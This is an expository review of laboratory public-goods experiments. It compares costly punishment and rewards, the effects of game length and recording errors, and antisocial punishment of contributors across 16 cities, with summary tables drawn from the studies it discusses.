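In Anderson and Putterman's experiment, the sessions with the lowest price of punishment had the highest contributions and the lowest earnings, much as in Egas and Riedl's. Among perfect strangers, a lower price seems to lead mainly to more punishment, and the groups have little chance to benefit later from what people learn from it.

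In fixed groups, a lower price can have the opposite effect on the total. Nikiforakis and Normann's players bought a third as many points at 4:1 as at 1:1, although each point did four times the damage. Players at 4:1 had much less free riding to punish, so this doesn't contradict the law of demand. After adjusting for how far each target had fallen short, Nikiforakis and Normann found that players removed more tokens from others as the ratio rose, up to about 3:1.

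### Ten rounds or fifty

Many of the early experiments lasted ten rounds or fewer. Engelmann and Nikiforakis note that groups in these experiments often earned less with punishment than without it, but that their earnings tended to improve as cooperation rose and people punished less. This suggested that punishment would raise earnings if the game lasted long enough.

Gächter, Renner and Sefton (2008) tested whether punishment raises earnings in longer games. They put 207 people in fixed groups of three and told them at the start whether they would play 10 or 50 rounds. In some of the groups playing each length, members could spend one token to take three from another member. Each contributed token paid 0.5 to each of the three members, a net gain of 0.5 for the group. A punishment point removed four tokens in total, so the group had to contribute eight extra tokens to make up the loss.

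*Why punishment is worth it in the end* (Yong, 2008) reports how much punishment changed contributions and earnings. Readers can calculate the cost of punishment from these figures, because each extra token contributed per member raised earnings by 0.5 before that cost.

| Effect of punishment, in tokens per member per round | 10-round game | 50-round game |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions | +3.6 | +9.6 |
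| Earnings before the cost of punishment | +1.8 | +4.8 |
| Net earnings | −4.7 | About +3 |
| Implied cost of punishment | 6.5 | About 1.8 |

Contributions rose more in the long game, and punishment cost much less. Once nearly everyone contributes, there are few shortfalls to punish, so the threat of punishment costs the group little. The extra contributions still raise earnings in every round.

The same shift was under way in Nikiforakis and Normann's groups at 3:1. In the first five rounds, punishment cost each member 5.4 tokens per round, and members earned less than those in groups without punishment. In the last five rounds, it cost 1.3 tokens, and members earned 8 tokens more than those in groups without it.

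The longer game did more than give players time to recover from a bad start. Yong reports that players in the 50-round game contributed more and punished less in their first ten rounds than players whose game ended after ten. They presumably saw that a bad reputation or a feud within the group would hurt them more with 40 rounds still to play. *The benefits of punishment* (2008), a summary from the University of Nottingham, likewise says that the possibility of sanctions was enough to keep most people contributing when they expected to be together for a long time.

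Average earnings dropped sharply in round 50. Some people took a last chance to free ride, and others punished although there was no later round in which punishment could help. Gächter argues that few real relationships end on a date that everyone knows in advance. But the known end is also a reason for caution about the other 49 rounds, because Ambrus and Greiner know of no formal test of the common claim that people in a long game with a known end behave as they would in an open-ended one.

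Punishment lowered earnings by 4.7 tokens per round in Gächter, Renner and Sefton's ten-round experiment but raised them by 3.3 in Nikiforakis and Normann's, although both used fixed groups, ten rounds and a ratio of 3:1. Contributions were worth slightly less to the group in Gächter, Renner and Sefton's game, but this explains only a small part of the difference. Evidently, the ratio and the number of rounds are not enough to determine whether a group gains or loses from punishment. When researchers later compared many more settings, the cost and impact of punishment predicted little.

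Members also could not tell who had punished them, so results may differ in long games where they can retaliate. The benefit depends on everyone receiving a fresh endowment each round, which limits the damage from early punishment.

Rockenbach and Wolff (2019), in *The Dose Does it*, removed that protection. Groups of four played 20 rounds, and each player's earnings from one round, plus 2 tokens, became their endowment for the next. If everyone contributes everything, the group's wealth grows by more than 60 percent per round, so a token destroyed at the start would have grown to about 110 tokens ten rounds later. Punishment at close to 3:1 could therefore make a group poorer for the rest of the game.

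Only a few of these groups cooperated for long. Groups that punished low contributors heavily in the first round often faced retaliation and did badly, while free riding spread in groups that never punished. The successful groups punished sparingly, and their punished members did not retaliate. A group's initial contributions did not predict its success. But only nine groups were able to punish, so it is hard to know whether restraint led to success or whether some groups had members who needed little punishing.

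### Punishing contributors by mistake

In all of these experiments, everyone could see exactly what the others had contributed. Ambrus and Greiner made this information less reliable in a 50-round game with 339 people in fixed groups of three. Each member either contributed all 20 tokens or kept them, and a contributed token again paid 0.5 to each member. In half the conditions, the computer listed one contribution in ten as "no contribution". It never listed a failure to contribute as a contribution, and everyone knew how the errors worked.

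Some groups could not punish, some could punish at 3:1, and some could punish at 6:1.

| Punishment | Contribution, accurate records | Net earnings, accurate records | Contribution, with errors | Net earnings, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 22.8 | 4.0 | 22.0 |
| 3:1 | 12.4 | 23.7 | 9.6 | 19.1 |
| 6:1 | 17.6 | 25.5 | 16.0 | 23.5 |

When records were accurate, earnings rose with the strength of punishment, as in Nikiforakis and Normann's experiment. When records contained errors, groups with 3:1 punishment contributed more than twice as much as groups without punishment but earned the least. Groups with 6:1 punishment earned about as much as groups without punishment.

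To break even in this game, each 3:1 punishment point must raise contributions by 8 tokens, and each 6:1 point by 14. With accurate records, each 3:1 point raised them by about 11. With errors, it raised them by only about 4, too few to break even, because players punished more than twice as much while contributions rose by less. At 6:1, each point raised contributions by about 18 tokens even with errors.

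Errors give punishers someone to punish even in a group where nobody free rides. If all three members contribute, the chance that the computer misreports at least one of them is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 percent, in every round. The cost of maintaining the threat of punishment therefore never falls as low as it does when records are accurate. As contributions rise, misreported contributors also make up a larger share of the apparent free riders. Judging from average contributions, that share was about 8 percent at 3:1 and about 29 percent at 6:1.

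Contributors who were punished were less likely to contribute in the next round. Punishment discouraged them somewhat less if they could see that their record was wrong. Earnings at the 3:1 ratio leveled off in the second half of the game, so more rounds would probably not have raised them.

Stronger punishment does better partly because it makes free riding unprofitable. A member who kept all 20 tokens gained 10 by doing so. In the first round with accurate records, such a member lost more to punishment than a contributor did, by about 5 tokens at 3:1 and about 13 at 6:1. Most groups at 6:1 soon reached full contributions, even with errors. But a contributor punished by mistake at 6:1 loses twice as much per point as at 3:1.

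With errors, groups earned clearly less at 3:1 than at 6:1. Ambrus and Greiner's regression suggests that the 3:1 groups also earned less than groups without punishment, but a simpler comparison of group averages does not support this. Punishment could push a player's earnings for the round below zero at 6:1 but not at 3:1, so the higher ratio may not explain the whole difference between the two conditions. An independent experiment by Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni (2010) also found that punishment can lower earnings when people are unsure what others gave.

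Even in groups with accurate records, punishment may not raise earnings in long games. Groups that could punish at 3:1 earned only 0.9 tokens more than those that could not, and the difference was not statistically significant. Gächter, Renner and Sefton had found a gain of about 3 tokens in a very similar 50-round game. The main difference between the games was that their players could contribute any amount, which may make it easier for a group to raise its contributions gradually.

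### High earners in two-person games

A group can gain from punishment while the people who do the punishing lose. Dreber, Rand and colleagues, in *Winners don't punish*, an experiment published in 2008, looked at who earned the most. Their 104 participants played a prisoner's dilemma with one partner at a time, and after each round there was a 75 percent chance of another with the same partner. A player had three options in each round:

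- **Cooperate:** pay 1 unit to give the partner 2, or 3 in some sessions.
- **Defect:** gain 1 unit and take 1 from the partner.
- **Punish:** pay 1 unit to take 4 from the partner.

Compared with participants who could only cooperate or defect, those who could also punish cooperated in 52 percent of decisions rather than 21 percent in one version of the game, and in 60 percent rather than 43 percent in the other. The option to punish made no significant difference to average earnings. The people who earned the most punished the least, and in one version the top five earners never punished.

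High earners may have punished less because they happened to meet cooperative partners and had nobody to punish. Dreber and colleagues therefore looked at what players did right after a partner had defected. High earners usually defected in return, while low earners were more likely to punish. This makes luck a less likely explanation, though the players chose their own strategies and may have differed in other ways.

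The result does not carry over directly to public-goods games. The winners did well by defecting in return, which in a pair hurts only the person who defected. In a larger group, it also harms the other contributors, as Roberts (2013) points out in *When Punishment Pays*.

Punishing was also less effective in this game than its 4:1 ratio suggests, because it took up the player's turn. A player who punished instead of defecting ended the round 2 units poorer and took 3 more from the partner, an effective ratio of 1.5:1. In a public-goods game with a second stage, members can contribute and punish in the same round. Partners in the two-person game also knew who had punished them and could retaliate in the next round. Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, found that punishment added nothing to the effect of cooperating in a two-person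 game, even when one player was stronger than the other, and that it sometimes provoked retaliation.

Roberts works out when punishing pays the punisher in a group that stays together. He assumes that free riders respond to punishment by contributing until the extra contributions have cost them as much as the punishment did. In the standard game at 3:1, a punisher spends 1 token to take 3 from a free rider, who then contributes 5 more tokens over the following rounds, since each costs the free rider 0.6. The punisher receives 2 tokens from these contributions, but the group as a whole gains only 3 and has lost 4 to the punishment. Under this assumption, a punisher can profit while the group ends up poorer.

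Nikiforakis and Normann's groups responded much more strongly. At 3:1, each punishment point was associated with about 13 extra tokens of contributions, worth roughly 5 tokens to every member. A punisher would therefore gain about 4 tokens per point after paying for it, while a contributor who left the punishing to someone else would gain 5. Punishers can thus earn less than other contributors in their group but more than they would have in a group where nobody could punish.

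## Experiments with rewards

Unlike punishment, rewards don't destroy money. At a ratio of 1:1, where the recipient gains exactly what the giver spends, they only move money between members, so any increase in contributions is a net gain for the group. At a higher ratio, rewards add to the group's total even if nobody contributes more.

The table shows these effects in the standard four-player game. The last column shows the case in which every member spends 12 tokens per round on rewards and receives an equal share of the others' rewards.

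| Ratio | Group total, per token spent on punishment | Group total, per token spent on rewards | Gain per member from mutual rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2:1 | −3 | +1 | 12 |
| 3:1 | −4 | +2 | 24 |

If everyone contributes fully, each member's earnings rise by 12 tokens, from 20 to 32. When each token spent on a reward gives the recipient three, members can gain twice as much by rewarding one another as by funding the project. A reward stage at this ratio gives the group a second way to cooperate, so high earnings may come from rewards rather than from contributions.

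Unlike a successful threat of punishment, rewards cost the senders money every round, and the cost rises as more people contribute. *The Effect of Rewards and Sanctions in Provision of Public Goods* (Sefton, Shupp and Walker, 2007) cites the sociologist Pamela Oliver's 1980 argument that punishment is more efficient when nearly everyone has to cooperate, and rewards are more efficient when a few cooperators are enough.

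### Rewards that only move money

Sefton and colleagues put 144 students at Indiana University into 36 fixed groups of four. Each member received six tokens per round, worth 10 cents each if kept, and the marginal per capita return (MPCR) was 0.5. After ten rounds, nine groups went on playing the same game. The other groups played a second stage, in which each member received six more tokens to keep or to spend on changing other members' earnings. Each token spent raised or lowered another member's earnings by the value of one token. Nine of these groups could only reward, nine could only punish, and nine could do both.

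As in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, the computer reshuffled the order of the members every round, so nobody could track one person or tell who had rewarded them. Everyone knew that round 20 was the last.

The table shows averages for rounds 11 to 20, calculated from the group data that Sefton and colleagues published. Members of groups without a second stage received an extra 60 cents per round, the value of six tokens, to keep earnings comparable.

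| Second stage | Contribution, all ten rounds | Contribution, last round | Earnings per member per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 31% | $1.46 |
| Rewards | 59% | 20% | $1.56 |
| Punishment | 59% | 51% | $1.25 |
| Both | 73% | 64% | $1.56 |

On average, groups with rewards contributed as much as groups with punishment and earned about 30 cents more per member per round. But contributions in the reward groups began to fall sharply in round 17. By the last round, they were below those of groups without a second stage, although the difference was not statistically significant. The reward groups' earnings advantage had also almost disappeared by then. They earned $1.32 per member, compared with $1.31 in the punishment groups.

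Members had almost stopped rewarding one another by round 20, when they spent only 3 percent of their second-stage tokens on rewards, down from 41 percent in round 11. Spending on punishment fell more slowly, from 31 to 16 percent. Sefton and colleagues also ran a session in which three groups could reward for 20 rounds instead of ten. In the last round, none of these groups gave rewards, and their contributions averaged 11 percent.

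With only nine groups per condition, the comparisons are imprecise. The increase in contributions was clearly significant only in the groups that could both reward and punish. It was borderline with rewards alone and not significant with punishment alone.

The 1:1 ratio also partly explains the poor earnings with punishment. In this game, each token spent on punishment had to raise contributions by two tokens to break even, but it raised them by only about 0.65. Two groups punished much more than the rest, but the other seven still earned an average of $1.39, less than groups without a second stage.

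Recipients seem to have responded to rewards by contributing more, so it is surprising that people stopped giving them. In Sefton and colleagues' statistical analysis, each token of reward was associated with the recipient contributing about one extra token in the next round, compared with about 0.1 for each token of punishment.

If the reward caused that extra contribution, it earned the group 10 cents, but the sender had spent 10 cents on the reward and got back only 5 from the project. Unless the recipient's contributions stayed higher for at least two rounds, the sender lost money while the rest of the group gained. Rewarding therefore has its own second-order free-rider problem, since everyone would prefer that someone else pay for the rewards.

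Sefton and colleagues suggest that a successful reward system may need to move money from low contributors to high ones. In their groups, high contributors gave and received the most rewards. Much of the money therefore passed between high contributors, which did little to reduce the free riders' advantage.

### Rewards in a single round

Walker and Halloran (2004), in *Rewards and Sanctions and the Provision of Public Goods in One-Shot Settings*, tested rewards and punishment at a 1:1 ratio when nobody could expect a later benefit. Their 48 students played several versions of the game once each, with new groups every time. The students made all their contributions before anyone rewarded or punished, so rewards and punishment could affect contributions only if students anticipated them.

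Neither rewards nor punishment raised contributions. Students gave 53 percent of their endowment when they could do neither, 48 percent when they could reward and 52 percent when they could punish, and the differences were not statistically significant. More than a third of students still paid to reward someone, and a similar share paid to punish. In other versions, a coin toss decided whether each reward or punishment had double its usual effect or none, and this made no significant difference either.

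The rewards were far too small to make contributing profitable. A student gained $5 by keeping all ten tokens, while the average student received about 40 cents in rewards.

Halloran (2006), in *Essays on Institutions for Facilitating Cooperation in the Provision of Public Goods*, repeated the experiment with another 48 students and added rewards and punishment at 2:1. Earnings in every row below include $2 worth of second-stage tokens.

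| Second stage | Contribution, out of 10 tokens | Share who rewarded or punished | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.77 | – | $17.77 |
| Rewards, 1:1 | 5.63 | 46% | $17.63 |
| Rewards, 2:1 | 6.25 | 63% | $18.89 |
| Punishment, 1:1 | 6.06 | 38% | $17.42 |
| Punishment, 2:1 | 6.60 | 29% | $17.74 |

Only punishment at 2:1 led to significantly higher contributions than the game without a second stage. This is modest evidence, because Halloran made four such comparisons and one could have reached significance by chance.

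Students earned the most with rewards at 2:1, making $1.12 more than in the game without a second stage. Of this gain, 64 cents was money created by the rewards themselves. The rest came from an increase in contributions that was not statistically significant.

Even at 2:1, the extra rewards did not cover the cost of contributing. Halloran's estimates imply that a student who gave one more token received about 23 to 39 cents in extra rewards, but would have gained 50 cents by keeping it. Punishment was an even weaker incentive, at about 15 cents for each token a student fell short of the others' average. If the threat of punishment raised contributions, students must have expected more punishment than they would have received.

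### Rewards between people who can recognize one another

Rand, Dreber and colleagues (2009), in *Positive Interactions Promote Public Cooperation*, obtained much better results with rewards. Their 192 participants played 50 rounds of the standard game in fixed groups of four, without knowing the number of rounds in advance. Each kept the same identification number throughout. Depending on the condition, after contributing, a member could pay 4 tokens to give another member 12, take 12 from them, or do either. Members then saw what each of the others had done to them.

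| Second stage | Number of groups | Groups that reached full contributions | Most a member could earn per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 4 | 32 |
| Punishment | 10 | 8 | 32 |
| Rewards | 11 | 8 | 56 |
| Both | 11 | 9 | 56 |

Contributions declined in groups without a second stage but stayed high in the other three conditions, with no significant difference among them. Members rewarded one another more often as the game went on, whereas those in Sefton and colleagues' experiment gave up rewarding.

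Groups that could reward also earned much more. The lowest-earning reward group earned more than the highest-earning punishment group. But these earnings are weak evidence about contributions. In every reward group, members gave at least half of the rewards they could have given, which was worth at least 12 tokens per member per round. Even if they had contributed nothing, they would have earned at least 32 tokens per round, the maximum possible in a punishment group.

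Rand and colleagues found that reward and punishment groups earned about the same share of the maximum possible in their respective conditions. They recognize that rewards brought in extra income, but argue that if rewards and punishment support contributions equally well, groups should prefer the one that creates something of value. Their examples include covering a sick coworker's shift and helping a friend move furniture, which may benefit the recipient much more than they burden the helper.

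Fixed identities allow two members to keep exchanging rewards. If each pays 4 tokens to give the other 12, both gain 8 per round. A member who stops paying gains 12 in that round, but the partner can see who stopped and do the same in the next. At a ratio of *r*:1, a selfish member does at least as well by continuing if:

chance of another round ≥ 1 ÷ *r*

For selfish partners to have a reason to keep exchanging rewards, the chance of another round must be at least one third when the ratio of benefit to cost is 3:1, and at least one half when it is 2:1. At 1:1, the exchange earns neither partner anything, so a selfish person has no reason to continue it even if the game never ends.

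When the computer hides or reshuffles identities, members cannot repay the person who rewarded them or stop rewarding someone who doesn't reciprocate. Participants in Sefton and colleagues' experiment had no profitable exchange of rewards to protect, and they could not have protected one in these ways.

Exchanging rewards can also support contributions if members reward only those who contribute. In Rand and colleagues' game, someone who keeps all 20 tokens gains 12. If the other three then withhold their rewards, that person loses 36 tokens and can save at most 12 by sending no rewards in return, so free riding leaves them at least 12 tokens worse off. Withholding a reward also saves a member 4 tokens immediately, whereas punishing would cost 4.

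A contributor may be tempted to keep trading rewards with a free rider, because withholding a reward may end an exchange that earns each of them 8 tokens per round. Rewarding can therefore last without supporting contributions to the project. In the one reward group where contributions collapsed, three of the six pairs still rewarded each other consistently.

### Carrot and stick together

Most laboratory studies examine reward and punishment separately, although people often have both options in daily life (Nikiforakis and Mitchell 2013, *Mixing the Carrots with the Sticks*). *The Carrot or the Stick* (Andreoni, Harbaugh and Vesterlund 2002) is an exception. In its two-person game, a proposer divided $2.40 with a responder and had to offer at least 40 cents. Some responders could then pay to raise the proposer's earnings, some could pay to lower them, some could do either and some could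 do neither. Each cent a responder spent changed the proposer's earnings by five cents. Each person made ten decisions, always with a new partner.

At this ratio, rewards could make generosity profitable. A proposer who made the lowest offer kept $2.00. One who divided the money equally kept $1.20, but a responder could raise this to $2.00 by spending 16 cents. But the option to reward had little effect on offers by itself. The option to punish had some effect, and the two together had a much larger one. Whether responders could punish also affected how much they rewarded.

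Players in this game divide a fixed sum, so they have no project to fund and cannot free ride on another person's rewards or punishments. The results support the idea that rewards and punishments can reinforce each other, but do not show that they do so in a public-goods game. The size of the rewards and punishments also matters. Halloran cites a one-shot version by the economist Uri Gneezy in which the option to give small rewards or punishments reduced offers, while the option to give larger ones raised them.

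Sefton and colleagues' groups likewise contributed the most when they could both reward and punish. They spent about as much on rewards as groups that could only reward, but only a quarter as much on punishment as groups that could only punish. Punishment cost each member about 8 cents per round instead of 30. A group that relies mostly on rewards may therefore be able to keep punishment in reserve at little cost.

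The wording of the instructions may have helped raise contributions, since the researchers used the words "reward" and "sanction". When they repeated the condition with neutral wording in six more groups, contributions averaged only 40 percent. But these groups had contributed just 30 percent in the first ten rounds, so their increase was similar to that in the original groups, which went from 59 to 73 percent.

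In Rand and colleagues' longer game, adding punishment to rewards did not significantly raise contributions or earnings. Among groups with both options, those more likely to reward average and above-average contributors had higher contributions, even after controlling for first-round contributions. The likelihood of punishing low contributors made no detectable difference. This comparison covers only ten groups and cannot rule out that cooperative people both reward more and contribute more. Still, the results suggest that punishment adds little once rewards work well, whereas in Sefton and colleagues' game rewards alone were too weak to sustain contributions.

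### Who receives rewards, and why people give them

Rewards mostly went to people who contributed more than the rest of their group. But Sefton and colleagues found that members far above the average received no more than those slightly above it, so rewards gave someone already slightly above average no reason to contribute more. Punishment matched contributions more closely, increasing the further a member fell below the average.

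In Rand and colleagues' reward groups, rewards also depended on the absolute amount a member gave. Only members who gave at least 16 of their 20 tokens were more likely than not to receive a reward from another member. Punishment depended on whether someone had given less than the others, whatever the amount. A group that settles on 10 tokens each may therefore stay there under punishment, while rewards like these give every member a reason to give more.

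The one-shot experiments show that some people reward others without expecting anything in return. Gratitude toward contributors could explain this, and so could a wish to make earnings more equal, since a free rider who rewards a contributor narrows the gap between them. In Halloran's experiment, low contributors gave about as many rewards as high contributors, so gratitude is unlikely to be the only motive. In Sefton and colleagues' reward groups, the people who contributed the most gave the most rewards. They had earned the least in the first stage, so a wish for equality is a poor explanation there. Rewarding was also the only action participants in these conditions could take toward others, which may have encouraged them to do it.

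The hope of a later benefit seems to add to these motives. Students in Halloran's one-shot game spent 23 percent of their second-stage tokens on 1:1 rewards, while Sefton and colleagues' fixed groups spent 41 percent when they began rewarding. But that hope cannot explain why the fixed groups ended at 3 percent, far below what strangers gave in a single round. People may have become less willing to give rewards after ten rounds in which they could not see who returned them. Contributions were also low by then, so fewer people had earned a reward.

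### When rewards last

Rewards sustained contributions as effectively as punishment in Rand and colleagues' experiment. Members could recognize one another, rewards were worth three times their cost, and nobody knew when the game would end. None of these conditions held in Sefton and colleagues' experiment, where members gave fewer rewards as the game went on. Because all three conditions differed between the experiments, comparing them cannot show how much each one mattered.

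These conditions seem to depend on one another. If Sefton and colleagues had let members recognize one another but kept the 1:1 ratio, a pair would still have earned nothing by exchanging rewards. A higher ratio alone would have made the exchange profitable, but members still could not have directed their rewards to the people who returned them. With a known last round, selfish members would also have had reason to stop before the end, though people who enjoy returning a favor might not.

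Extra rounds did not help when a reward was worth only as much to the recipient as it cost the giver, and doubling the value of rewards did not significantly raise contributions among strangers. Rewards are therefore most likely to work as well as punishment in lasting relationships where people can help one another at little cost to themselves and stop helping those who free ride. Punishment is riskier in these relationships because the person punished knows whom to punish in return.

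## Experiments on retaliation and the punishment of contributors

Most participants in the early punishment experiments were students in Western Europe or the United States, and they mainly punished people who had contributed less than they did. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same game in 16 cities around the world. In some of these cities, people punished contributors as harshly as free riders. Herrmann and colleagues used the term antisocial punishment for punishing someone who had contributed at least as much as the punisher.

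### The same game in 16 cities

The participants were 1,120 undergraduates of similar age and mostly middle-class background. They played the standard four-player game in fixed groups for ten rounds without punishment and ten with punishment at 3:1, usually in that order. Nobody learned who had punished them.

The table shows average contributions out of 20 tokens and average earnings per member per round. The earnings with punishment are weighted averages of figures in Suleiman and Samid (2021), *Punishment Strategies across Societies*, a reanalysis of the same data. The earnings without punishment are calculated from the contributions.

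| City | Contribution without punishment | Contribution with punishment | Earnings without punishment | Net earnings with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | 25.6 | 27.9 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | 26.9 | 27.7 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 | 26.1 | 25.5 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 | 25.6 | 25.1 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 | 24.1 | 24.1 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 | 24.7 | 24.0 |
| Bonn | 9.2 | 14.5 | 25.5 | 24.1 |
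| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | 22.9 | 23.1 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 | 24.8 | 23.9 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 | 26.3 | 20.0 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | 25.8 | 17.8 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 | 26.4 | 18.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | 26.0 | 11.0 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 | 23.2 | 17.0 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 | 24.6 | 13.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | 23.8 | 13.2 |

With punishment, average contributions ranged from 29 percent of the endowment in Athens to 90 percent in Boston. The cities differed only about half as much without punishment, and a city's contributions without it were a poor predictor of its contributions with it. Students in Melbourne gave the least without punishment but almost three times as much with it, while those in Muscat gave about half their tokens either way. Punishment raised contributions in 11 cities, with at least weak statistical significance, and made no significant difference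 in the other five.

The effect on earnings was much less favorable. In Boston, members earned about 2 tokens more per round with punishment than without it. In the next eight cities in the table, earnings differed by at most 1.4 tokens either way. In the last seven, members earned 6 to 15 tokens less per round with punishment, even though contributions rose in Minsk, Samara and Istanbul. In six of those seven, members ended up with less than the 20 tokens each would have kept if nobody had contributed or punished.

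A longer game might have reduced these losses. In *Uncovering the Heterogeneity behind Cross-Cultural Variation in Antisocial Punishment*, Bruhin, Janizzi and Thöni (2019) estimate that earnings with punishment rose by about 0.7 tokens per round across all groups, then fell by more than 4 in the last round. At 0.7 tokens per round, groups in Muscat would have needed many more rounds to catch up.

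### Where the punishment fell

Cities differed little in how heavily people punished free riders. Students in Boston spent an average of 0.96 tokens punishing someone who had contributed up to 10 tokens less than they had, and 2.74 punishing someone who had contributed 11 to 20 less. But antisocial punishment was rare in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham and heavy in Muscat, Athens and Riyadh.

Herrmann and colleagues ranked the cities by antisocial punishment and compared this ranking with several others. A rank correlation of −1 would mean that one ranking was the exact reverse of the other.

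| City average compared with antisocial punishment | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Contributions in all rounds with punishment | −0.90 |
| Increase in contributions compared with the rounds without punishment | −0.76 |
| How much low contributors gave in response to each punishment point | −0.87 |
| Contributions in the first round with punishment | −0.78 |

The third correlation suggests how antisocial punishment causes harm. When high and low contributors lose the same amount to punishment, it destroys money without giving anyone a reason to contribute. People may also feel less ashamed of being punished where punishment does not clearly signal disapproval.

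The last correlation complicates this explanation. Students chose their first-round contributions before they experienced any punishment, yet contributions were already lower in the cities where antisocial punishment later became common. The students may have expected contributors to be punished, or these cities may have differed in some other way that led people both to contribute less and to punish contributors.

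Herrmann and colleagues compared groups that had started with similar contributions. Each additional point of average antisocial punishment in a group was associated with contributions about 2.2 tokens lower in the remaining rounds, or 1.3 tokens lower when they compared only groups in the same city. Each additional point spent on punishing free riders was associated with contributions about 0.5 tokens higher. These comparisons make it harder to attribute the whole pattern to differences between cities, but low contributions could still have provoked some of the antisocial punishment within a group.

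### Civic norms and the rule of law

Herrmann and colleagues looked for an explanation in two national indicators. One came from the World Values Survey, an international poll that asks people how justified it is to evade taxes, claim benefits they are not entitled to or dodge fares on public transport. The other rates the quality of a country's courts, police and contract enforcement.

Antisocial punishment was heavier in countries where people were more tolerant of cheating and where the rule of law was weaker. Each relationship remained significant when the researchers held the other indicator constant. People punished free riders more in countries with stricter civic norms, but the rule of law made no significant difference. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that people who trust the courts and police are less inclined to take revenge, so punishment among peers may work best where formal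 institutions work well.

Sixteen student samples cannot establish that either indicator causes the difference. Two of the cities are Swiss, so the samples represent only 15 countries, each with a single score on each indicator. The regressions include about 20,000 decisions about whether to punish a contributor and treat every group as independent, even though all the groups in a country have the same scores. As a result, the estimates look more precise than they are.

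These countries also differ in many other ways, such as how individualistic they are, and individualism was also related to antisocial punishment. With so few countries, it is hard to tell which characteristic matters. Weak institutions might encourage revenge, a habit of revenge might weaken institutions, or something else might cause both.

Students at one university also may not represent their country, and matching samples on age and class does not ensure that they are alike in other ways. Students in the two Swiss samples behaved similarly, but no other country had a second sample. Studies that pool experiments from more societies can provide a stronger test.

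### The people who punish contributors

Suleiman and Samid sorted the 1,120 students by whom they punished over the ten rounds:

| Whom the student punished | Share of all students | Lowest and highest share in any city |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 18% | 9% in Chengdu, 41% in Boston |
| Only people who gave less | 40% | 12% in Muscat, 58% in Chengdu |
| Only people who gave as much or more | 7% | 3% in Melbourne, 15% in Muscat |
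| Both | 35% | 11% in Boston, 63% in Muscat |

Few people punished only contributors. Most antisocial punishment came from people who punished both contributors and free riders, and these people were a majority of the students in Muscat, Athens, Samara and Riyadh.

Bruhin and colleagues reached a similar result without defining the types in advance. They fitted a statistical model with a fixed number of types, estimated how each type punishes and how common it is, and then calculated which type each person most resembled. Two types fit the data well, but adding a third made it unclear which type many people belonged to. About 65 percent of students punished only free riders, and 35 percent punished both free riders and contributors.

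The second type made up 18 to 22 percent of students in the English-speaking, Protestant European and East Asian samples, and 44 to 59 percent in the ex-communist and Arabic-speaking samples. In Athens and Istanbul combined, the share was only 24 percent, despite heavy antisocial punishment.

Groups made up entirely of people who punished only free riders earned 25.5 tokens per member per round, compared with 15 in groups entirely of the other type. But this comparison is partly circular, because the punishment used to identify the other type also lowers the group's earnings.

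The types were also not very stable. Bruhin and colleagues classified everyone separately in the first and last five rounds. Of the 314 people who punished both free riders and contributors in the first five rounds, only 153 were still of that type in the last five. Overall, 76 percent of people stayed in the same type, but mostly because the larger type was so common. Antisocial punishment may therefore depend on what happens in the group as well as on who is in it.

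Eriksson, Cownden and colleagues (2014), in *'Altruistic' and 'Antisocial' Punishers are One and the Same*, compared members of the same group and found that those who more often punished people who gave less than the group's median also tended to punish people who gave more. The correlation averaged only 0.29 but was positive in all 16 cities. How much people had contributed when punishment was not possible was unrelated to how often they later punished low contributors. This agrees with Weber and colleagues' finding that free riders punish too.

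Eriksson and colleagues then ran an experiment with 160 people in Sweden in which, in some rounds, another member decided how much of a player's endowment to contribute. A large contribution still benefited the group, but at that player's expense. Among players who had punished low contributors and never high ones in the ordinary game, 60 percent punished a member who contributed a large amount of their money, while only 37 percent punished one who contributed little. Many players who had seemed to be defending cooperation were therefore willing to punish someone for contributing to the group with their money.

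### Two meanings of a high contribution

Herrmann and colleagues define antisocial punishment relative to the punisher's own contribution. If someone who gives 2 tokens punishes someone who gives 5, this counts as antisocial even if the other two members give 15. Andrews (2024), in *Who punishes?*, therefore looked at the absolute amount the target contributed.

By this measure, contributing more did not lead to more punishment in any city, and it led to significantly less everywhere except Riyadh and Muscat. Players who gave nothing punished others who gave nothing more often than they punished full contributors. In most cities, then, antisocial punishment narrowed the difference between how much high contributors and free riders lost to punishment, but it did not make high contributors the main targets. Andrews also mentions a 2018 reanalysis by Ting Fu and Louis Putterman that compared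 targets with their group's average and reached conclusions similar to the original study's.

### Who raised their contributions

Punishment could raise contributions by deterring free riders or by encouraging people who were already willing to contribute. Suleiman and Samid argue that the second effect was larger. They compared how much each type of punisher contributed with and without punishment. People who never punished and people who punished only free riders raised their contributions the most, and most of each group's increase came in the first round with punishment. People who punished contributors raised theirs less.

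However, this comparison does not separate free riders from willing contributors. Suleiman and Samid classified people by how they punished, not by how much they had given when nobody could punish them. Suppose someone gave 3 tokens without punishment and 18 with it. Few people would give more than 18, so anyone this person punished would mostly have given less. The classification would therefore count this person as a cooperator rather than as a free rider deterred by the threat of punishment.

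Fehr and Gächter's comparison addresses the question more directly, because they identified free riders by how they behaved without punishment. Those people gave much more when others could punish them, though part of the increase may only reflect unusually low earlier contributions. The large increase in the first round better supports another of Suleiman and Samid's conclusions, that expecting punishment raised contributions more than receiving it did.

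### Revenge and striking first

Contributors are the people most likely to punish free riders, so a free rider who wants revenge has reason to suspect them even when punishment is anonymous. Across all 16 cities, people who received more punishment in one round spent more on punishing contributors in the next. Herrmann and colleagues regard this as a sign of revenge.

Suleiman and Samid doubt this explanation. Among the eight cities with the most antisocial punishment, the relationship was significant at the 5 percent level only in Samara and Seoul. But these two cities had the largest samples, with 152 and 84 students, while the other six had between 44 and 68. An effect of the same size could easily have gone undetected in the smaller samples.

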